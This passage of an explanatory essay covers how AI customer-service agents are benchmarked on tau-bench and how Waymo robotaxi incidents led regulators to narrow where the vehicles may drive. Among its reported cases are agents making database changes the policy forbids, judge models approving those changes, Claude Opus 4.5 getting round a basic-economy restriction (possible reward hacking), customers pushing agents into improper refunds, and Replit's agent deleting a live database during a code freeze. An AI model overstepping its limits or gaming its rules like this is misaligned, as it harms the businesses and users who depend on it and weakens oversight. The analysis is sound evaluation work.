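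The agent acts by sending a message or calling a tool. Program code determines what each tool does to the database. Unlike in the blocks world, many preconditions appear only in the policy, and the tool works whether or not they are met. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a conversation in which the agent called the cancellation tool even though the policy did not allow the cancellation, and the database recorded it.

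The domain therefore has two boundaries, one set by what the tools can do and a narrower one set by what the policy permits. Only the model's interpretation of the policy keeps the agent within the narrower one.

### Scoring by the final database

For each task, the benchmark specifies the changes a correct agent would make to the database. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, the agent succeeds only if the database at the end matches the expected one. If the right answer is to refuse a refund, the database should end up unchanged. Some tasks also require the agent to give the customer certain information.

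This kind of scoring is easy to run and gives the same result every time, but it ignores how the agent reached the final database state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing and ends the conversation passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In those tasks the database should stay unchanged, and the scoring doesn't require the agent to explain the refusal. An agent can also misstate the rules to a customer and still pass, which is why *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) checks an agent's statements about the policy separately from its actions.

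A company needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so Sierra introduced a measure called pass^k. It estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks:

pass^k = (1/T) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of attempts at task i, and cᵢ is the number of those attempts that succeeded. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts and k is 2, the task contributes 6/10, because both attempts succeeded in 6 of the 10 possible pairs of attempts.

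Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Both have a pass^1 of 80%, but the first agent's pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while the second's is still 80%. A company could use the second agent by having a person handle the tasks it always fails, but the first agent may fail on any task.

Mistakes by the simulated customer can also lower pass^k. Barres and colleagues found such mistakes in 40% of the retail conversations they examined, and critical ones in 12%. If every critical mistake made the attempt fail and mistakes were independent, a perfect agent would have a pass^5 of 0.88⁵, or about 53%.

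### A customer who can act

In the first two domains, only the agent can change anything. A technical-support agent often has to get the customer to act, for example by restarting a phone. In the telecom domain, the simulated customer therefore has a simulated phone with 15 tools that change its settings and 15 that read them. The agent can switch on roaming for the customer's line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode.

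Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralized POMDP, a decision problem in which two players each see part of the state and have their own actions. The state includes the two databases and the history of messages and tool calls. The phone's settings limit what the customer can truthfully report, which made the simulation more reliable. Critical mistakes fell to 6% of the conversations examined.

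A program generated the telecom tasks. Each basic problem has three parts: a function that causes the fault, the tool calls that fix it, and a test of the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Combining these problems gave 2,285 tasks, of which 114 were selected. The program also checks that a task stays unsolved until every fix is in place, so an agent that does nothing cannot pass. The test checks only whether the fault is gone, so an unforeseen repair would count as a success.

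Having to guide the customer made the tasks much harder. The agent scored about 20 percentage points higher when it had all the tools itself. In the normal setting, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%.

### The basic-economy ticket

Anthropic's November 2025 model announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, describes an airline task in which the model found an option that the benchmark's designers had not expected. A distressed customer with a basic-economy ticket wants to fly two days later. The policy does not allow changes to basic-economy flights, so the expected answer is to refuse.

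The model found another rule, under which "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It proposed upgrading the customer to economy first, at extra cost, and then changing the flights, which the policy allows for an economy ticket. The final database differed from the expected one, so the benchmark marked the attempt as a failure.

In blocks-world notation, changing the flights has the precondition that the ticket is not basic economy, and upgrading the cabin satisfies it. STRIPS would find the same two-step plan. Whether the plan is acceptable depends on whether the two rules fully express the airline's intent.

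Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". The policy explicitly allows cabin changes on basic economy tickets, so whoever wrote it had not simply forgotten them. The customer pays for the better cabin, and the higher fare includes the ability to change flights. An airline might well prefer this outcome to losing the customer.

On the other reading, the model got round a restriction the airline wanted. Airlines sell basic economy cheaply because the buyer gives up flexibility. If anyone can buy that flexibility back later, passengers have less reason to pay for it in advance. This reading is stronger if the customer can then downgrade to basic economy and recover the difference, because they would end up with a basic-economy ticket on different flights, which the first rule forbids. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* presented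 the episode under a heading about creative reasoning that looks like rule-bending. Anthropic notes that in other contexts, clever ways round intended constraints could count as reward hacking, in which a model games its rules or objectives.

The text of the policy supports Anthropic's reading, at least for a customer who stays in the better cabin. The main evidence for the other reading is the answer key, but whoever wrote it may simply not have thought of the upgrade. An airline that wanted to stop customers from upgrading to gain the right to change flights could make that right depend on the fare they originally bought. The state would then have to include that fare, because the agent could not work it out from the current cabin after an upgrade.

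### Errors in the answer key

The key was unreliable in many other tasks. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, an audit by researchers at Amazon, estimated that wrong answers and inconsistencies limited the best attainable score to roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in retail. These are some of the errors they corrected:

- In a retail task, the expected answer exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different version of the product.
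- In an airline task, the agent was supposed to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delay. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, and this customer wanted to do neither.
- In another airline task, the key accepted a new booking only if it had no checked bags, when bookings with three, six or nine bags would also have followed the policy.

The first two errors penalized agents for following the policy. The third resembles the basic-economy case, since only one acceptable final state was listed when there were several.

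Many of the customers' instructions were also incomplete, including 31 of the 50 in the airline domain. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two cards on file, only one of which matched the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, filled in the instructions and ran the same models again. GPT-5's score on the airline tasks rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%. Some of this increase comes from the clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer.

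A second, independent audit reached a similar result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used language models to search records of 13 models' attempts, then checked each airline task by hand. They found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, the database or the grading contained errors. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

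These two averages imply that the models' pass^5 on the flawed half was under 2%. The search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, so removing the flawed ones was bound to raise the scores. Even so, the 20.8% is hard to defend as a measure of ability, because the agent that does nothing gets 38% on the same tasks for any k. Princeton University's leaderboard now offers a separate version of the airline test that leaves out 24 tasks as faulty, according to its page *Benchmark*.

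### Scores in 2026

When Sierra released τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks. By autumn 2026, a fairly small model could do much better in the retail domain. Toloka, a company that sells training data, reports in *Data your model hasn't seen* that a version of Qwen3.5-27B it had trained on 1,540 business tasks scored 86.8%, 8.9 percentage points above the original model. The *tau2-bench* entry in Stanford AIMS's database of AI tests lists the 2025 benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

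Sierra released a successor, *τ³-Bench*, in March 2026. It includes corrections to the older domains, many of them from the Amazon audit and several from Anthropic, and adds a banking domain whose rules fill 698 documents. The agent has to search these documents for the relevant policy. Some tools appear only there, so the agent starts without a full list of its actions. To handle a disputed payment, it may have to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

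At release, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave it exactly the documents each task needed, it solved only 40%, so most of the difficulty was in applying the rules rather than finding them.

The successor also tests agents that talk to customers by phone. With background noise and interruptions, these voice agents solved 26% to 38% of the tasks, while text agents that reason before answering solved about 85%. Sierra found that identifying the customer was the most common obstacle. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, it cannot find the customer's record, and every later step fails.

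### Changes that the policy forbids

An average score does not distinguish an agent that wrongly refuses a request from one that cancels a booking by mistake. Im separated these failures in a November 2026 study, which recorded every database change in 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail domains of τ²-bench. Without extra safeguards, agents changed the database when they should have left it alone in 19.3% of the airline conversations and 0.8% of the retail ones.

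The airline figure may be too high, because Im used the benchmark's key to decide when a change was expected. By that standard, upgrading the basic-economy customer is forbidden. But the problem is real, since two people who read a sample of 120 conversations confirmed 11 forbidden changes.

A deployed service has no answer key, so companies often use another language model to judge the transcripts. Im's judge approved at least 10 of the 11 conversations with forbidden changes, even when it had the policy. A stronger judge approved 6 without the policy. With the policy, it rejected all 11, but it also rejected most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly.

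Im also tried to stop changes that the policy forbids before they happened. One safeguard checked the evidence for a change, another asked the agent to correct a rejected change, and a third ended the conversation and passed it to a person. They produced no statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes. In the conversations that Im traced, the safeguards relied on their own description of the state, a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. The policy depends on both, so the safeguards rejected valid requests.

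### Replit's coding agent and the production database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database that held records on more than 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had been using the agent to build an application.

The task concerned the application's code. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, so at the time of the deletion the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. Its tools could still change both the code and the production database, which holds the running application's data. The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. As with the airline's cancellation tool, the software did not block commands that the instructions prohibited.

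Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. The company began to separate development databases from production databases automatically, so that an agent could not alter live data during development. It also announced work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss changes but cannot make them. Masad pointed out that users could restore a project from a backup, and said Replit would make the agent consult the company's documentation.

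Separating the databases removes an action from the agent's action space. The planning mode does the same for the length of a freeze, so the user can choose a setting instead of relying on the agent to keep following an instruction. Backups leave the action available but let the user restore the earlier state. None of these measures requires the model to get better at interpreting what the user wants.

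### Inferring the scope or stating it

People who build these agents disagree about how much of the intended scope they need to spell out. Some think a capable general model can work out the scope from context, just as a new airline employee knows, without a written rule, not to give away flights. They argue that no policy can cover every case, so an agent that may take only listed actions will fail customers whose problems nobody foresaw.

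Opus 4.5's upgrade shows what a model can do with this freedom. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the related argument that an agent shows ability when it succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut, and that evaluators should not prescribe the method. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in use, so it matters whether the agent took a dangerous step and whether the shortcut would still work if the setting changed slightly.

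Training can also make a model check the rules more often before it acts, though not every time. In Toloka's tests, Qwen3.5-27B looked at the company's documents before its first change to the data in 49.6% of new tasks. After further training, it did so in 81.5%.

The opposing view is that tools and permissions must define the scope, because a model's judgement can fail and some mistakes are expensive. Customers also have reasons to influence that judgement. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 valid airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A persistent customer can mislead an agent that infers what is allowed from the conversation.

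A more capable model does not help if the context leaves the question open. Both readings of the basic-economy rules fit the text, and it has no further evidence about what the airline wanted. It can ask a supervisor if its designers gave it a way to. In Lemkin's case the instruction was clear, but the agent's permissions did not match it.

Permissions cannot fully replace judgement, however, because a tool can enforce only conditions it can check against recorded data. It is easy to block a coding agent from a production database, but much harder to write a program that decides whether a customer's reason for a refund is convincing. Permissions can also repeat the designer's omissions. If the airline's tools refused to change flights on any ticket currently in basic economy, an agent could still upgrade the ticket and then change the flight.

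A compromise that takes less work is to check the agent only when it is about to change something. Cuadron and colleagues found that changes made up 14% to 18% of an agent's steps. Their system reminds the model of the relevant rules before each change and asks the customer to confirm it. On the corrected airline tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 72.1% to 80.3% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. On the corrected retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the system than without it.

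Asking the customer to confirm catches misunderstandings about what the customer wants. It does little to protect the airline, since a customer who has talked the agent into an improper refund will gladly confirm it. For actions like refunds, the company needs a limit in the tool or approval from its own staff. With a coding agent, the user who confirms a change often also owns the data, so asking Lemkin to confirm would have given him a chance to stop the deletion.

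## Robotaxis: a domain set by standards, permits and regulators

A company that runs driverless taxis in California has to tell the state where, when and in what weather its vehicles will drive. The state can reject that description or narrow it later, whereas Replit could decide by itself what its coding agent should be able to change. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, narrowed its domain several times after its vehicles drove into floodwater and roadworks. In November California barred the company from the state's freeways.

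### The operational design domain

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which it is specifically designed to function. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The term and this definition come from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International that is best known for its levels of driving automation. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the same definition in a letter to Waymo.

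An operational design domain (ODD) is much coarser than a state space. "A dry freeway at night" is one condition, but it covers every possible arrangement of vehicles on that freeway. The driving software separately represents the position, speed and type of each object around the vehicle. An ODD can include situations that the software has no good way to represent.

The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives engineers a common vocabulary for writing an ODD. It has three main parts:

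| Part | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | the road and its fixed or temporary structures | road type, lanes, junctions, tunnels, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | weather, light, particles in the air, connectivity | rain, darkness, smoke, loss of a radio signal |
| Dynamic elements | moving road users and the vehicle's own motion | heavy traffic, pedestrians, emergency vehicles, speed |

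A lane closed by cones belongs under scenery and a police car under dynamic elements. Some situations involve both, as when police cars weave across a freeway to hold back traffic, closing a road that otherwise looks open.

For each entry, engineers state whether the system can handle it and within what limits. They also have to decide what an omission means. In the blocks world, any fact missing from the problem file is treated as false. If an ODD includes freeways but doesn't mention roadworks, one reader may conclude that the vehicle can't handle roadworks, and another that the ODD includes roadworks on freeways.

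### What a vehicle does at the boundary

Under J3016, a level 3 system that is about to leave its domain prompts a person to take over. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4, so the system must, without relying on a person, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. It must do the same if a sensor or computer fails. A level 5 system would not be limited to a specific domain.

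The vehicle can pull over to the kerb on a quiet street, but on a freeway, stopping in a traffic lane may be more dangerous than continuing to the shoulder or the next exit. The system therefore has to plan how to stop as well as decide whether to stop.

The vehicle also has to detect when it reaches the boundary of its domain. It can check the area and the time with a map and a clock, but detecting rain requires a sensor and a threshold. To recognise a closed lane, it has to interpret signs, cones and parked trucks, which differ from one site to the next. If it misses them, it keeps driving as normal, so it never moves to a minimal risk condition.

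United Nations rules apply the same idea to cars with drivers. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, and since 2023 it has allowed up to 130. The system must detect when it is about to leave its domain, ask the driver to take over, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on draft rules for automated driving in general, including vehicles without a driver. The draft would require manufacturers to present a reasoned case, with evidence, that a system is safe in its domain. The UN's vehicle forum planned to vote on it in June.

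UN approval does not apply in the United States. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly afterwards, through investigations and recalls. The states largely decide where driverless taxis may operate.

### How California records the domain

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a driverless vehicle may operate. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs authorisation from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

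In October 2018, the California DMV gave Waymo the state's first permit to test without anyone in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, by day or night, in fog and light rain. In September 2021, the DMV announced permits that let Waymo and a rival, Cruise, charge for their services (California DMV, 2021). The two companies' domains differed, even within San Francisco. Cruise's permit covered parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph, while Waymo's covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph.

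The California DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the old area covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, in Southern California, mainly the city of Los Angeles. The new one covers the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo then asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve a new passenger safety plan for the expanded ODD in *Advice Letter 0004*. The commission approved the plan in August 2026 in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*.

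Under the California DMV's rules, a company that wants to change its domain must apply to amend the "operational parameters" of its permit. Under the 2018 version, manufacturers had to name common conditions in which their vehicles could not drive reliably, and the rules gave snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones as examples. Manufacturers also had to certify that their vehicles could not drive themselves outside the declared domain. The rules therefore listed construction zones as a possible limit eight years before Waymo had trouble with them.

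The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that new rules in 2026 let officials change the boundary during an emergency by declaring a temporary zone that driverless vehicles must leave and may not enter. This could help at a fire or a long closure, since the vehicle doesn't have to detect the problem with its cameras. It would help less with a police operation that begins within seconds and moves along the road.

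The rules also leave a good deal to the DMV's judgement. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the department can grant a deployment permit only if it finds that the manufacturer has done enough testing, and it decides what counts as enough.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars* (Coren, 2018) notes that this happened even though a safety driver was in the car.

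The US National Transportation Safety Board found that radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The vehicle was travelling at about 43 mph, so she was more than 100 metres away, and a car braking hard from that speed can stop in about 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. For most of that time it treated her as stationary or as moving along a traffic lane.

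With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. The designers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the vehicle began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

The board found that the system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Herzberg was not at a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The board named the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

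The road, hour and weather were ordinary for Uber's tests, but the software's description of people was narrower than the domain in which Uber was using it. The state also lost the Markov property whenever the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, because a person's current position alone does not show which way they are walking. Longer-range sensors would not have corrected either fault.

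### A domain redrawn after a flood

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo vehicle without passengers came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo reported the defect to NHTSA in May and recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes the temporary remedy as a change to the system's "approved scope of operation". Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from times and places where faster roads were likely to flood.

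The software had already detected the water, so better detection alone would not have fixed the problem. The new boundary depends on the weather and the map rather than on the vehicle's reaction to water, so Waymo can check it before a trip begins. The drawback is that vehicles also avoid many roads that turn out to be dry.

### Ramps and cones

Waymo's freeway problems had begun earlier that month in Phoenix. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its vehicles failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones in one event on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles recognised and responded to closures.

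On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles then capable of driving on freeways without a driver. Waymo said the system may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

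A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why these are different faults. Suppose a vehicle can either stay behind a hazard, at a cost H, or move into a lane that may be closed. Let C be the cost of entering a closed lane and p the vehicle's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed. If it minimises expected cost, it changes lane when

p × C < H.

With H = 5 and C = 100, the vehicle changes lane only if it estimates the probability of a closure at below 5%. If it misreads the cones and estimates 2%, it enters a closed lane. Now suppose it correctly estimates 100%, but the designers set C at 4. It still enters, because 4 is less than 5. A perfect detector of construction zones would prevent only the first error. Waymo has not published the calculation its software makes, which is surely more complicated, but any system that weighs one danger against another can go wrong in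 both ways.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. According to an amended filing from July, also published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority than other hazards, and slows a vehicle when it detects that it may be in one. The update also improves the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures for identifying planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to help a vehicle that had entered one.

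Every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Waymo reported that it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the resumption to late July.

### Back in the closed lanes

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the later recall documents, which list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

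Three vehicles drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter dates this to 5 November in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which better fits the three incidents of 9 November.

A day later, by both Potter's and Rivers' accounts, a Waymo vehicle met a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead where crews can remove debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo vehicle tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

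In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that this shows a general difficulty. When he first encountered a traffic break, he did not know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, as other drivers do. He sees driving as partly a social activity in which people constantly improvise rules that no traffic code contains. Dreyfus made much the same objection to micro-worlds, but Hogan is more optimistic and expects companies to solve such cases one at a time, "recall by recall".

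A designer can also prepare for unfamiliar cases by writing a general rule instead of listing them. The rule "Do not overtake a police car with its lights on unless an officer waves you past" would have covered this traffic break, even if nobody at Waymo had ever seen one. Such a rule needs exceptions, such as for a police car parked on the shoulder, but far fewer than the number of entries in a catalogue of police manoeuvres.

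### The order of 11 November and the two recalls

On 11 November the DMV amended Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits to bar its driverless vehicles from every freeway in California. The department called their operation on freeways "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones where people were working. It said the latest incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures. KQED reported that the traffic break also contributed to the order.

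The order became public on 17 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, although the DMV has no authority outside California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered these trips: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo's service on surface streets continued, at more than half a million trips a week.

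On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. Each appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was keeping its vehicles off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall.

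If the vehicle moved because it could no longer see the officer, it treated an observation as the state. An order to stop remains in force when a truck blocks the car's view of the officer. In a POMDP, the agent would keep a belief, here the probability that the order still stands. Suppose there is a 5% chance each second that the officer cancels the order. After three seconds without a view of the officer, the probability that it still stands is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the vehicle should wait. A policy that used only the current camera image could drive on, because the image would show an open junction and perhaps a green light.

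### Which failures were failures of the domain

Each incident has three possible explanations. The vehicle may have left its domain without detecting that it had. It may have met a condition inside its domain and handled it badly. Or the description of the domain may have been too coarse to separate conditions the vehicle could handle from those it couldn't. For each incident, the table gives the explanation that the official findings and Waymo's accounts best support.

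| Incident | What is known | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, March 2018 | the design did not consider pedestrians outside crosswalks | bad handling inside the domain |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | the vehicle detected the water, slowed and continued | bad handling |
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | vehicles did not recognise closure signs | a boundary that went unnoticed |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | wrong priorities, failure to recognise the zone, or both | not settled between bad handling and an unnoticed boundary |
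| Route 101, November 2026 | vehicles entered an active closure | not settled |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | the vehicle tried to pass police cars | bad handling |
| Hidden officer, before the November recall | the vehicle followed an officer's directions, then lost sight of the officer | bad handling |

For the freeway closures, the answer depends partly on how one reads the domain. A lane full of workers is outside the domain of every car, with or without a driver. But a freeway with a closed lane is still an ordinary freeway, and driving on it includes noticing the cones and staying in the open lanes. The DMV takes this second view. According to MyNewsLA, the DMV's conditions require Waymo to prove that its vehicles can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles "within their operational design domain".

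On that view, a vehicle's first mistake at a closure was bad handling inside the domain. Once past the cones, it was somewhere it should not have been, and it could make a second mistake by failing to detect this. Waymo's June filing describes vehicles that may enter a construction zone and "drive at speed" there. A vehicle that had detected where it was would have slowed, stopped or asked for help. The change that makes vehicles slow down when they detect a possible construction zone addresses this second mistake.

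The responses from Waymo and the DMV are evidence that the domain was too coarse. Both excluded freeways altogether, although most stretches have no roadworks at any given moment. A narrower rule, such as "no freeways with closed lanes", would have been less disruptive, but the vehicles could not reliably recognise closed lanes. Waymo could check a schedule of planned closures, as it had begun to do after Phoenix, but this would miss closures that crews set up early or in the wrong place, as well as every traffic break.

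The coarse boundary helps the regulator, since anybody can see whether a robotaxi is on a freeway. Its coarseness did not cause the incidents. Excluding construction zones in the permit would not have changed what the Phoenix vehicles did, because they did not recognise the signs. The public evidence suggests that Waymo's incidents came mainly from faults in recognition and priorities. The remedy had to cover so much road because there was no finer boundary that the vehicles could reliably detect.

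### What Waymo's crash rates measure

Waymo responds to criticism mainly by citing its safety record. Potter reports the company's claims that its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, over the miles driven without a person at the wheel.

Waymo's researchers arrive at such figures by dividing the number of crashes by driverless miles and comparing the result with a rate for human drivers in the same areas. They calculate the human rate from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven. They adjust for injury crashes that people never report to the police, and for where in each area Waymo drives, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile. In 2025 they published a peer-reviewed study of this kind covering 56.7 million miles.

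The comparison is much better than setting Waymo against a national average, and the differences are too large to be chance. If human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 5, the reduction would still be between about 88% and 98% after allowing for the statistical uncertainty in a count of 5. But the researchers work for Waymo, and the result depends on their estimate of the human rate. For example, they have to make an assumption about how many human crashes go unreported, while Waymo must report its own to NHTSA.

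The choice of domain also affects the crash rate. A company that keeps its vehicles off roads likely to flood avoids crashes there, while the comparison still includes human drivers' crashes in bad weather. Avoiding those crashes benefits passengers, but it does not show that the software drives better than a person in the same conditions. The 2025 study compared driving on surface streets, so it cannot support a claim about freeways.

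More importantly, the rate includes only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions in the eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November, so they add nothing to its crash rate. They did put road workers at risk, because a crew behind cones assumes that no car will come through. Waymo can have fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still endanger those workers, so its figures don't contradict the DMV's finding.

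Robotaxis may also be more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake as one another. Five Waymo vehicles drove past closure signs in Phoenix on one day, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another. In the June filing, Waymo estimated that the defect was present in 100% of the recalled vehicles, as one would expect if they all run the same software. When one robotaxi misreads a row of cones, the others may well do the same until Waymo changes the software or closes the road to them. Shared software also makes repairs faster, since Waymo can update thousands of vehicles within weeks.

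### The conditions for returning to freeways

The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to MyNewsLA, the company has to prove that its vehicles recognise and safely handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and anything else they may meet within their domain. The DMV will then review the measures and keep the restriction in force if it finds remaining deficiencies. Potter notes that the DMV has given no timetable.

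Waymo can still collect evidence, because it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. But nobody can check every possible closure the way researchers checked every cell of VerticalCAS, because the possible arrangements of cones, signs, trucks and police manoeuvres don't form a finite grid. Waymo will have to rely on samples from the road and from simulation.

Showing that a failure is rare takes a large sample. Suppose the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a vehicle enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes it encounters. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an entry, because a vehicle that failed once in 1,000 encounters would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of achieving that. The encounters would also have to be independent and typical of future ones. A thousand passes by the same row of cones would provide little more evidence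 than one pass. If Waymo changed the software partway through, it would have to argue that the earlier results still applied.

The June recall is a reason to ask for strong evidence. Waymo had named the causes, changed the software to address each one and updated the whole affected fleet, yet its vehicles entered closed lanes eleven times in the autumn. NHTSA is investigating a similar sequence with school buses. Claims Journal reports that Waymo vehicles passed stopped buses with flashing red lights, and that most of these cases happened after the company said it had deployed a remedy. The investigation covers nearly 3,000 vehicles, and school buses stop on the surface streets where Waymo still operates.
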